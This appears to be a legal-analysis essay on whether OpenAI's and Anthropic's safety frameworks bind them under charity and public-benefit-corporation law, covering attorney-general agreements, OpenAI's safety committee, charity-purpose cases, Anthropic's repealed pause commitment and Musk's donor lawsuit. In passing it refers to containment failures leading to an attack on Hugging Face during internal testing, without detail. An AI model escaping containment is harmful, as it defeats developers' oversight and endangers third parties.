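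Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter one of the "key concessions". It is less clear how much the Charter requires. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The narrow reading, that OpenAI keeps this promise by leaving a web page up, is weak because the second half of the sentence also states what OpenAI Group will do, and California's attorney general relied on it in deciding not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary more plainly describes OpenAI Group as "using" the principles.

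On the broader reading, the Foundation has promised the state that OpenAI Group will follow the Charter. Following the Charter is still not part of OpenAI Group's purpose because, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, the company's certificate omits even the promise to stop and assist.

The Charter also gives little support for treating the Preparedness Framework as part of OpenAI's purpose. It commits OpenAI to research on making AGI safe and to "adequate" precautions, but it contains no capability thresholds or required tests, so a developer could skip one of the Framework's tests and still follow every principle in the Charter.

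#### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation applies its duty to the mission to individual releases through the committee, which OpenAI's board announced in May 2024. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The memorandum preserves the committee's powers under a board resolution of September 15, 2024. It also requires a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right", in line with its earlier practice, over the company's actions on safety and security. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a corporation to agree with a stockholder not to take certain actions without approval, so the contract is probably valid. Neither the contract nor the resolution was public as of September 2026.

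The committee can halt a release even where the "applicable risk thresholds" would allow it. It would have no reason to do so if passing under the framework were enough to satisfy the mission, so OpenAI can't answer a complaint about a dangerous release just by showing that the model passed.

The clause gives the committee authority to halt a release but doesn't oblige it to do so when a model fails a test. If the committee let a failing model through, it would have to justify that decision under its general duty to the mission, and the failed test would be evidence against it.

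It is also unclear how far the committee's power reaches before release. The better reading is that the committee can also stop a test, because its oversight covers "model development and deployment". But it may require measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, and a lawyer for OpenAI could read that phrase as the upper limit. That limit would matter in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing, when there was no release to halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is clearer, and requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, whatever the plans for releasing it.

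In practice the committee depends on the information it is given. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is entitled to the information OpenAI Group's board regularly receives and to any other safety information the board gets. The clause doesn't entitle him to information management never sends to the board. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the containment failures that led up to the Hugging Face attack. But Kolter testified in the Musk trial that he had met no pushback when the committee used its authority, and that its requests for more data had delayed releases beyond the two it formally asked to delay.

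The same coalition found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The Foundation's directors can therefore fix a staff shortage on the committee, and it would be hard for them to blame the company for one. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, treats the apparent lack of staff as a possible breach because it reads the memorandum as requiring the Foundation, rather than OpenAI Group, to staff the committee properly. The Foundation did meet the deadline for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026.

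#### The missing framework

Neither agreement makes the Preparedness Framework a term. The memorandum comes closest with the phrase "applicable risk thresholds", which implies that OpenAI has thresholds but doesn't require it to keep any particular ones.

The omission was probably deliberate, because the same memorandum bars OpenAI Group from amending another internal policy, its Corporate Governance Guidelines, without the Foundation's written approval. The negotiators could have included the Preparedness Framework in that clause but didn't. The memorandum also excludes any other "understandings, oral or otherwise" on the same subject, which makes it very hard to argue that everybody assumed the framework was an unwritten term.

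A plaintiff has two ways around this, both difficult. The committee's approval right must be "consistent with current practice", and in October 2025 that practice included the framework's procedure, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approved or rejected them, and the committee oversaw the decisions. A plaintiff could argue that the memorandum preserves the committee's role in this procedure. The claim that it also preserves the thresholds would be hard to support.

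The other argument concerns the information that OpenAI and its advisers gave California's attorney general, who relied on it in agreeing not to object to the restructuring. If that information included a misleading account of how OpenAI followed its framework, he could say that OpenAI had undermined the basis of the agreement. But that would be a complaint about how OpenAI obtained permission to restructure, and it wouldn't make each later breach of the framework a breach of the memorandum.

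#### Who can enforce the agreements

The parties to the California memorandum are the attorney general, acting for the people of the state, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI Group is not a party, so the promises about its behavior are the Foundation's. The memorandum applies only to the parties, so users, stockholders and campaign groups almost certainly cannot sue under it. They can only lobby, as Teri Olle of Economic Security California did when she urged the attorney general, Rob Bonta, in an Economic Security Project press release to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI".

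The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Bonta would most likely ask the court to order OpenAI to do what it had promised. He could also rely on powers outside the memorandum, because it reserves all his rights and California law separately makes him responsible for ensuring that charities comply with their certificates. Jennings is in a similar position in Delaware. Her document is a statement of her decision, not a contract in the usual form, so she might prefer to rely on her ordinary powers over charities. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general made their decisions conditional on OpenAI keeping its commitments and reserved the right to go to court.

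For either of them, the hard part is showing that a mistake at the company is also a breach by the charity. Employees of OpenAI Group run the tests and release the models, while the charitable purpose binds the Foundation. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general can step in if the committee fails to stop a dangerous release for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation's directors keep people on the company's board who undermine the mission. A skipped test therefore becomes a matter of charity law once the Foundation's directors approve it, ignore it, or fail to set up any way to find out about it.

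Bonta also has simpler options than a charitable-purpose claim. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 as part of an investigation that includes the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Attorney General's office in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and he sued the company in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint also covers deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The state can prove deception or a public nuisance without proving that anyone breached a charitable purpose.

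### Anthropic's policy and its trust

Anthropic has no comparable agreement based on charity law, because it isn't a charity and no charity controls it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy gets its authority from the company's own board. Under the versions in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board had to consult the trustees but could adopt an amendment without their consent.

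The same versions gave staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to tell the board about any that posed a material risk. They did not give the trustees power to order compliance or halt a release. Anthropic said in its 2023 account of its governance that the trust would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but notice alone does not allow the trust to block them.

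The trustees can replace the three directors they alone elect with people who take the policy more seriously, though three directors are not a majority. They could also complain publicly or resign. They are unlikely to sue, because Delaware lets only stockholders with a substantial holding sue to enforce a PBC's balancing duty, and the trust has a single share with no claim on profits.

If the trustees did nothing about a serious breach, they might violate their duty under the trust agreement. But only the company and its larger stockholders can enforce that duty, and the company would be very unlikely to sue the trustees for failing to discipline it.

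OpenAI's committee therefore has much more power over a single release than Anthropic's trust does. Anthropic's arrangement helps a plaintiff in one way, because the directors approve the policy themselves and would struggle to describe it as the safety team's work alone.

### A term or a piece of evidence

None of these routes has yet made a framework part of either company's purpose. A plaintiff can still use a framework as evidence of what the purpose required, which changes what each side has to prove.

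If the framework were a term, the plaintiff would only have to show what it required and that the developer did something else. Good reasons for the departure would matter only to the remedy, if at all, and it would not matter that the model turned out to be harmless. A developer that followed every line would also have a strong defense, even if the framework was far too weak.

If the framework is evidence, the plaintiff has to show that the decision itself fell outside the mission or breached the directors' duties. The framework can help prove that the developer knew about the danger and once considered a certain precaution necessary and practical. The directors can answer that they had since learned something new, or that another safeguard did the same job. Following the framework helps the directors' case but isn't conclusive.

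American courts already deal with this problem in accident cases involving companies' own safety rules. A customer who slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart store in Indiana won at trial after the judge told the jury to treat the store's safety manual as evidence of what the store considered ordinary care. The state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 2002, reasoning that a company may set itself stricter rules than the law does and shouldn't be worse off for doing so. The manual could still be relevant, but the legal standard was what a reasonable store would do. The analogy with AI isn't perfect, since there is no established practice from which a court could learn what a reasonable developer of dangerous models does. That probably makes a developer's own framework more important as evidence.

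How much weight a framework deserves depends on who adopted it and what they said it was for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is weaker on who adopted it, because OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and the directors' committee only oversees the result. To use the framework against the Foundation's directors, a plaintiff would have to show that the directors knew about it and relied on it. OpenAI's statements about its purpose give it more weight. The introduction to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a narrower policy from May 2026, states the mission and then presents OpenAI's safety commitments as what it does "to pursue that mission". In announcing that policy, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

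Vague wording weakens a framework in both roles, though a court that had to apply it as a term would at least have to decide what it meant. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this and said the relevant language was ambiguous. A claim about the mission could avoid that dispute over wording, because it would depend on whether the release was too dangerous for the directors to approve.

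OpenAI's Astra model shows more clearly the difference between treating the framework as a term and treating it as evidence. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework called for an update before any model reached the Critical level, since the existing text did not specify safeguards for such a model. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It had promised an update in August but had not yet published one. If the framework were a term, OpenAI would have been in breach that day, however well it guarded the model. If the framework were only evidence, the missed update would be much less damaging, because OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training and testing and had listed safeguards that included isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights. A plaintiff would have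 to show that these measures were inadequate, and could cite OpenAI's own earlier view that the rules should come before the model.

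## Whether weakening a safety framework changes the purpose

A developer can break a rule in its safety framework, repeal it, or do both. According to Anthropic's revision log (2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after the deadline in its Responsible Scaling Policy. At the same time, it published a new version of the policy that doubled the interval between tests from three months to six.

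The late tests broke a rule, but nobody would call a three-day delay a change of purpose. The board was entitled to adopt the longer interval, yet that decision affected every later model. Someone who objects to a repeal can't point to a broken promise, so they have to argue that the purpose itself ruled out the new policy. But a repeal is a deliberate decision by the board, while a missed test may be an engineer's mistake that the directors never heard about.

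### Changing a charity's purpose

A charity formally changes its purpose by amending its certificate of incorporation. In Delaware, a majority of the directors can normally do this, unless the members also have a vote, and they don't usually need the attorney general's permission. English law is stricter because a charitable company needs the Charity Commission's consent.

An amendment doesn't necessarily free the assets a charity already holds for its old purpose. To redirect them, directors may have to ask a court for cy pres, the procedure for choosing a new purpose close to the original. Courts traditionally allow this only when the original purpose has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable, and the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* adds "wasteful". OpenAI would have no realistic chance of meeting this test today, because AGI can still benefit humanity and a purpose doesn't become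 impracticable when a charity loses market share by pursuing it carefully.

Charities must also notify the attorney general before certain transactions. California requires 20 days' notice before a charity incorporated there disposes of substantially all its assets. Massachusetts requires 30 days' notice if such a transfer would materially change the charity's activities. Both rules apply to transfers of property, so rewriting a safety policy wouldn't require notice under either.

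Directors can also abandon a purpose by ceasing to carry it out, without amending anything. Two California cases concern this kind of change, and a Massachusetts case shows how far a formal amendment can cure it.

### A college and two hospitals

The College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons had trained osteopaths since 1914. Osteopathy is a branch of medicine that emphasizes the muscles and skeleton. In 1961 most of the college's trustees resolved to take "osteopathic" out of its name and seek accreditation as a conventional medical school. Three trustees sued the other 23. California's attorney general saw no reason to act, because he thought the changes would not harm the public interest.

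In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the Supreme Court of California allowed the suit to proceed. It held that the attorney general had used the wrong test, since a charity doesn't fulfill its trust "merely by applying the assets in the public interest". The college's articles allowed it to teach every branch of medicine, and it already taught a good deal of conventional medicine. However, it taught these subjects to people training as osteopaths, and the court accepted that a change of emphasis alone could breach the purpose. Because the court was ruling on the complaint, it had to assume that the plaintiffs' facts were true, and it left for trial whether the trustees had broken their trust. The college became a conventional medical school and later joined the University of California.

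In 1971 the board of Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, at a rent that would reach at least $1 million a year. The charity planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics in poor parts of the city. A trial court approved the lease.

In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The judges assumed the clinics would be a good use of the money, but considered this irrelevant. The charity's articles described a hospital and didn't mention clinics. The charity had run a hospital continuously since 1927, raised money for one, and told the tax authorities that this was its business. It could use some of its income for clinics, but couldn't give up the hospital and keep the assets.

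In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital*, the charity did amend its purposes. Its founders organized it in Massachusetts in 1892 to run a hospital on the principles of homeopathy, which treats illness with tiny doses of drugs. Mary Ida Converse set up a trust in 1932 that paid for the building. By 1974 the bylaws also allowed orthodox medicine. The board authorized the sale of the hospital to a for-profit company in 1984, and in 1985 it widened the purposes to include "any activity that promotes the health of the general public". The charity planned to become a grant-making body.

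In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court found nothing wrong with the hospital's amendments to its purposes. State law let a charity change its purposes, and the court refused to add a rule that new purposes must further the old ones. But the board could not spend Converse's money, or unrestricted gifts made before the 1985 amendment, on the broadest of the new purposes. The ruling is fairly narrow because the hospital's bylaws incorporated the Converse trust and included a promise never to conflict with it.

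The court then made broader remarks that were not necessary to its decision. It said that if amending the purposes were enough to redirect all of a charity's money, boards would have "unfettered discretion" over gifts people had made for something else. The attorney general gave the example of a home for abandoned animals whose board turns it over to vivisection.

### Telling means from ends

These cases suggest testing whether the purpose stated in the certificate would still describe the organization's main work after the change. The organization's long practice and public statements are evidence of how to interpret that purpose. If the description would still fit, the directors have changed only the means of pursuing the purpose; otherwise they have changed the purpose itself, and it is no defense that the new one is just as good.

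Under this test, Queen of Angels could have closed a ward or replaced its surgeons, even negligently, without changing its purpose, because it would still have been running a hospital.

The test is harder to apply to an AI developer. It is easy to tell whether a charity is running a hospital, but many policies could serve OpenAI's purpose. If the articles of Queen of Angels had said "to improve the health of poor people in Los Angeles", the clinics would probably have been a change of means rather than purpose. OpenAI's broad purpose therefore helps the company answer critics who say that a weaker safety rule amounts to a new purpose.

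Critics could answer that the court in *Queen of Angels* also relied on what the charity had done and said, and that OpenAI has told the public for years that it tests dangerous models before releasing them. That evidence should carry some weight. But the court thought the articles alone showed that the hospital was essential, and the charity's history only confirmed it. OpenAI's history can likewise confirm that its purpose includes safety, but using it to add a particular threshold to the certificate would go much further.

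### How a PBC changes its public benefit

A PBC can change its purpose more easily. The board proposes an amendment to the specific public benefit in the certificate, and the stockholders vote on it. Since creating the form in 2013, Delaware has twice lowered the required vote.

| Rules adopted in | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to change the public benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of each class of stock, including non-voting stock | Two-thirds of each class, including non-voting stock |
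| 2015 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock |
| 2020 | A majority of the voting stock | A majority of the voting stock |

The lower voting thresholds made the form easier to adopt, weaken or abandon. A company can still require a larger majority in its certificate. Unless Anthropic's certificate does so for this kind of amendment, the founders could approve the change with their Class F share alone, which carries 50.1% of the vote, though the board would have to propose it first. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval.

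Cy pres doesn't apply because a PBC doesn't hold its assets for charity. *Queen of Angels* is also an imperfect fit because a PBC can carry on any lawful business. Directors who neglect its public benefit have therefore not exceeded its powers, though they may have failed in their balancing duty. Charity cases can help decide whether Anthropic has moved away from its stated benefit, but they don't determine the remedy.

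### What OpenAI must tell the attorney general

OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General adds a warning system on top of these rules. The Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's certificate;
- an amendment that removes or materially reduces the Foundation's special rights as the Class N stockholder;
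- moving either organization's headquarters out of California.

The notice must include all material facts, and an incomplete one doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction and bill the Foundation for reasonable costs. He can't veto the transaction, so if he objected and the Foundation went ahead, he would have to go to court.

Changes to the Preparedness Framework are not on the list, so it doesn't require OpenAI to tell him before deleting a threshold for biological weapons, although it does require notice before OpenAI moves its head office to Nevada. The list also omits changes to the Foundation's own mission, but changing only that mission would break the memorandum's requirement that the two missions be identical.

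A separate clause requires advance notice of "any material changes" to the authority of the Safety and Security Committee, but does not specify how far in advance. It would cover a new framework that took away the committee's power to halt releases, but not one that only raised every threshold. The attorney general might still hear about the higher thresholds at his quarterly meetings with OpenAI Group's senior staff, for which OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission.

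The omission mostly affects timing. He can challenge a framework that abandons the mission even without notice, but he may then not read the framework until OpenAI has released a model under it.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The most important repeal so far was Anthropic's, on February 24, 2026. Until then, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

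Version 3.0 removed that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry standards are more demanding than the company's own plans. They call for, among other things, a strong argument that even a team backed by a major state couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also sets public goals in a new Frontier Safety Roadmap, but explicitly does not treat them as hard commitments.

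Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the repeal. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". That phrase would be useful in court because it shows the company defending the repeal as a way of serving its purpose.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It makes a similar promise if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. The new version also gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say it lacked before. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from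 everyone else's, both the board and the trust must approve its Risk Report, in which it explains why going ahead is justified.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself so it couldn't back out later. The warning is a good answer to the claim that the pause was part of Anthropic's purpose, since a company doesn't normally reserve the right to drop its purpose if competitors won't share it. It is a weaker answer to anyone who relied on the impression that the commitments were binding.

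The Tech Trenches newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* called the pause the only part of the policy that had really bound the company. It noted that Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion when the promise appeared and $380 billion when Anthropic dropped it. The article accepted that Anthropic's reasoning was sound and did not claim that the valuation caused the change. It was right not to, because a company can become more valuable and revise its policy in the same month for unrelated reasons. A plaintiff would need meeting minutes or messages to connect the two.

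Under the test from the charity cases, this was a change of means, though a big one. Anthropic's certificate calls for responsible development, and after February the company was still testing its models, applying safeguards and explaining its decisions. The best counterargument comes from *Holt*. Under the old policy, some risks were unacceptable whatever the benefits, while under the new one Anthropic is supposed to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. A plaintiff could call that a change of emphasis like the college's. But the college's articles included the word "osteopathic", while Anthropic's certificate doesn't mention pausing, and people who take the danger seriously disagree about whether a responsible developer should pause if others don't.

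Later events also suggest that Anthropic did not give up caution as an aim. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic can end this pause when it likes, but it could not set aside the old commitment at will while that commitment was in force.

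### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework less often. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI graded each model's risk from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

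The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels and made the test whether the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It also removed persuasion from the tracked areas. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. A new clause let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still protect its models better than the competitor did.

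Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, noticed that the company no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models (versions given further training for a particular use) unless it was releasing the weights. OpenAI had left this out of its own list of changes. Adler thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it and ignore it, but he wanted OpenAI to admit that it had backed away. This is sensible policy, and it also matters legally, because an open repeal suggests that the directors believe they can defend the new rule. Leaving the repeal out of the list of changes gives others a reason to ask why they did so.

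None of these revisions comes close to giving OpenAI a new purpose. A charity that wants AGI to benefit everyone can reasonably handle political persuasion through its usage rules, just as a hospital can move a clinic to another building. The clause on competitors is closer to a change of purpose, because a competitor's recklessness doesn't make OpenAI's own release beneficial. But the clause's conditions keep the decision tied to the public's safety. If OpenAI dropped them and allowed itself to match whatever its competitors released, it would have a real problem, because a purpose that "benefits all of humanity" would no longer explain how it chose what to release.

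### Many small revisions

Companies rarely repeal a safety framework all at once. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the ninth as current on December 2. Some of the changes strengthened the policy and others weakened it.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between rounds of tests; fewer prescribed methods | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
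| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help with state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Fewer employees see the full Risk Reports | The trust approves outside reviewers; Anthropic discloses redactions |

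A board can't avoid its charity's purpose by departing from it gradually. In *Holt*, the trustees had changed the name, applied to two accrediting bodies and signed an agreement with a professional association. The court considered these steps together and asked where they were taking the college. In *Hahnemann*, the charity moved from homeopathy to orthodox medicine and then to anything that promotes health. The court compared the last stage with the terms on which the charity had accepted the money, not with the previous stage.

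Under the same approach, a court would compare the developer's latest policy with its certificate, so a long changelog doesn't by itself show a breach. Critics usually compare the latest policy with the first one, which is natural but legally mistaken. If nine revisions have each left the developer within its purpose, a tenth causes a breach only if it takes the developer outside what the certificate allows.

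A series of revisions can still reveal a motive, particularly if a company keeps relaxing rules just before they would apply. The May 2025 change looks bad in this respect because Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model released under it. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question didn't depend much on the few employees capable of stealing a model. That may well be true, but a plaintiff would want to know when anyone at the company first raised this reason.

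Anthropic's changes to its threshold for automated AI research suggest the opposite. The company redefined the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that steady or slowing progress would not count as crossing it, even if AI tools were making that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic probably would not have announced this nine days before its stock market debut if it had been redefining the threshold to avoid crossing it.

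The drift is also fairly easy to trace, because Anthropic publishes its old policies and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals it has completed or substantially changed. An outsider can therefore compare any version with the certificate. A court would find that the purpose had changed only if the policy became much weaker than the current text, for example by letting executives release any model without assessing whether it was dangerous.

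## Whether public safety pledges bind gifts made in reliance on them

A donor's terms can restrict a charity more than its certificate does. Hahnemann Hospital's board, for example, could widen the charity's purposes but could not spend Mary Ida Converse's money on the broadest of the new ones. So even if a safety pledge is not part of OpenAI's mission, it might still bind the gifts of donors who gave because of it. This is likely to benefit very few donors, because developers seldom make safety pledges to raise donations, and nearly all the money in AI comes from people who expect something in return.

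### How a gift becomes restricted

In most restricted gifts, the donor sets the restriction in a letter, a will or a gift agreement. If she says the money is for cancer research, a charity that accepts it must spend it on cancer research. If she names no purpose, or gives the money for the charity's "general uses and purposes", the charity can spend it on anything its charter allows. Connecticut's highest court held in a 2023 ruling, summarized in Hall Approved's *Derblom v. Archdiocese of Hartford*, that those words add no restriction because every charity must already keep within its charter.

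The wording of a charity's appeal can also restrict how it uses the gifts it receives. If it asks for money to buy an ambulance, it can't spend the donations on a new roof, even if the donors sent checks without a note. California has put this rule into a statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17510.8*. Accepting contributions creates a charitable trust and a duty to use them "for the declared charitable purposes for which they are sought". The duty also falls on anyone who solicits money on the charity's behalf.

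Section 17510.8 isn't limited to fraud and expressly restates existing trust law, although the legislature was mainly worried about crooked fundraisers. Its findings, in Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009), describe appeals from which "an insignificant amount, if any" of the money reached a charity. The medium of the appeal doesn't matter. The definition of a solicitation in LegalFina's *Section § 17510* covers newspapers, advertising and "any other manner or means whatsoever", which must include a web page, provided the page asks for money.

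A uniform act on the funds that charities hold has a similar rule, and nearly every state has adopted the 2006 version. The act defines a "gift instrument", the documents that set a gift's terms, to include "an institutional solicitation", so a fundraising letter can supply terms the donor never wrote down. The terms must be in a written or electronic record. Under the official comment, a document counts only if the donor and the charity both knew its terms, or should have known them, when the donor gave. A safety framework on a developer's website could pass that test if the appeal linked to it, but probably not if the donor happened to come across it.

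### Whether the donor can sue

A restriction is of limited use to a donor who can't enforce it. In 1986 the Carl J. Herzog Foundation agreed to match up to $250,000 that the University of Bridgeport raised for scholarships for disadvantaged students in medical fields. The foundation paid in full, and the scholarships went to nursing students until the university closed its nursing school in 1991. According to the opinion in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport*, published on FindLaw, the foundation alleged that the university had mixed the money with its general funds and spent it. The foundation asked a court to order the university to set aside $250,000 for the scholarships or, failing that, send the money to a local charity that would honor the agreement.

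In 1997 the Connecticut Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether the university had broken the restriction. It held that under the common law, a donor who has completed a gift can't sue to enforce its terms unless they reserved a right in it, such as a right to take the money back. Otherwise, it is up to the attorney general to enforce them.

The foundation argued that the first uniform act, which Connecticut adopted in 1973, had changed this. The act let a charity drop a restriction with the donor's written consent, and the foundation sensibly reasoned that the right to refuse is worth little if the charity can go ahead anyway. But the drafters had written in their commentary that the donor "has no right to enforce the restriction", because they wanted to protect donors' tax deductions, which depend on giving up control of the money. A dissenting judge complained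 that the university could now double-cross its donor with impunity unless an elected attorney general acted.

Donors can sue more easily in California. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on terms that would move it to another medical school if UCLA didn't meet the conditions. UCLA failed to appoint anyone qualified, and a state appeals court let the donor sue. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers went further, holding in a January 2026 order (*Musk v. Altman*, on FindLaw) that anyone who creates a charitable trust has a special interest in enforcing it, even without a clause that redirects the money.

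Where the donor sues therefore matters a great deal. The Connecticut court cited a 1979 Delaware decision that gave the attorney general the exclusive power to enforce charitable trusts. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation and argued that California's statute on who may sue did not apply to it. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, operated, and allegedly broken its duties in California.

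### Musk's gifts and OpenAI's promises

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $5 million a quarter in the early years and $12.7 million for office rent. Journalists have reported higher totals, such as $45 million (Fortune, 2025) and $44 million (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*), but the judge treated $38 million as undisputed.

Musk and OpenAI had no gift agreement. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* points out that this was unusual, since disputes over a donor's intentions normally involve a written one. Musk relied mainly on emails and conversations among the founders. He said he gave the money on the terms that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI had said similar things in public. Its founding announcement, which Latsonas quotes, promised "to build value for everyone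 rather than shareholders".

Musk's best evidence came from the autumn of 2017, when the founders had realized that building AGI would cost more than donors were likely to give. On September 20 he emailed that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Sam Altman answered the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a benefit corporation.)

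The other evidence was less favorable to Musk. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", and he testified that by 2017 he had started to suspect he "was being swindled". OpenAI also argued that he had given most of the money before anyone made these assurances. Musk kept paying the rent for 18 months after OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all the intellectual property it had developed by then to that subsidiary.

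### The rulings before trial

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. He mainly argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI's leaders breached it by turning OpenAI into a closed, profit-seeking business. In California, a charitable trust requires an intention to create it, property, and a charitable purpose.

In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she considered the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but thought it was a "toss-up" whether they had created a trust. Fortune reported a strong indication that she would be inclined to stop the conversion if Musk proved that a trust existed.

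OpenAI then asked her to reject the claim without a trial. It argued that Musk had simply supported its general purposes, and that he no longer had any legal interest in the money because much of it had passed through donor-advised funds. These are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard, which legally own whatever the donor puts in, so the donor can only advise on where it goes. The judge rejected the second argument because the funds had made the gifts to OpenAI on Musk's advice. Ruling otherwise would have left a great many charitable gifts without a donor who could enforce them.

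The first argument was that Musk's alleged terms added nothing, because OpenAI was already a nonprofit committed to open source when he gave. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor can still make a charity's existing character a term of the gift. This is the most useful part of the order for someone who gave because of a safety pledge, since by the same logic a donor could require a developer that already tests its models to keep testing them. The parties disputed whether Musk had attached any terms, so she left that question for trial.

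### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and the jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. It had to consider claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, Musk argued that he gave for the safe, open-source development of AI, to benefit humanity and not to enrich anyone. He said the breach came in 2023, when OpenAI gave Microsoft valuable rights to its technology and a larger share of its profits.

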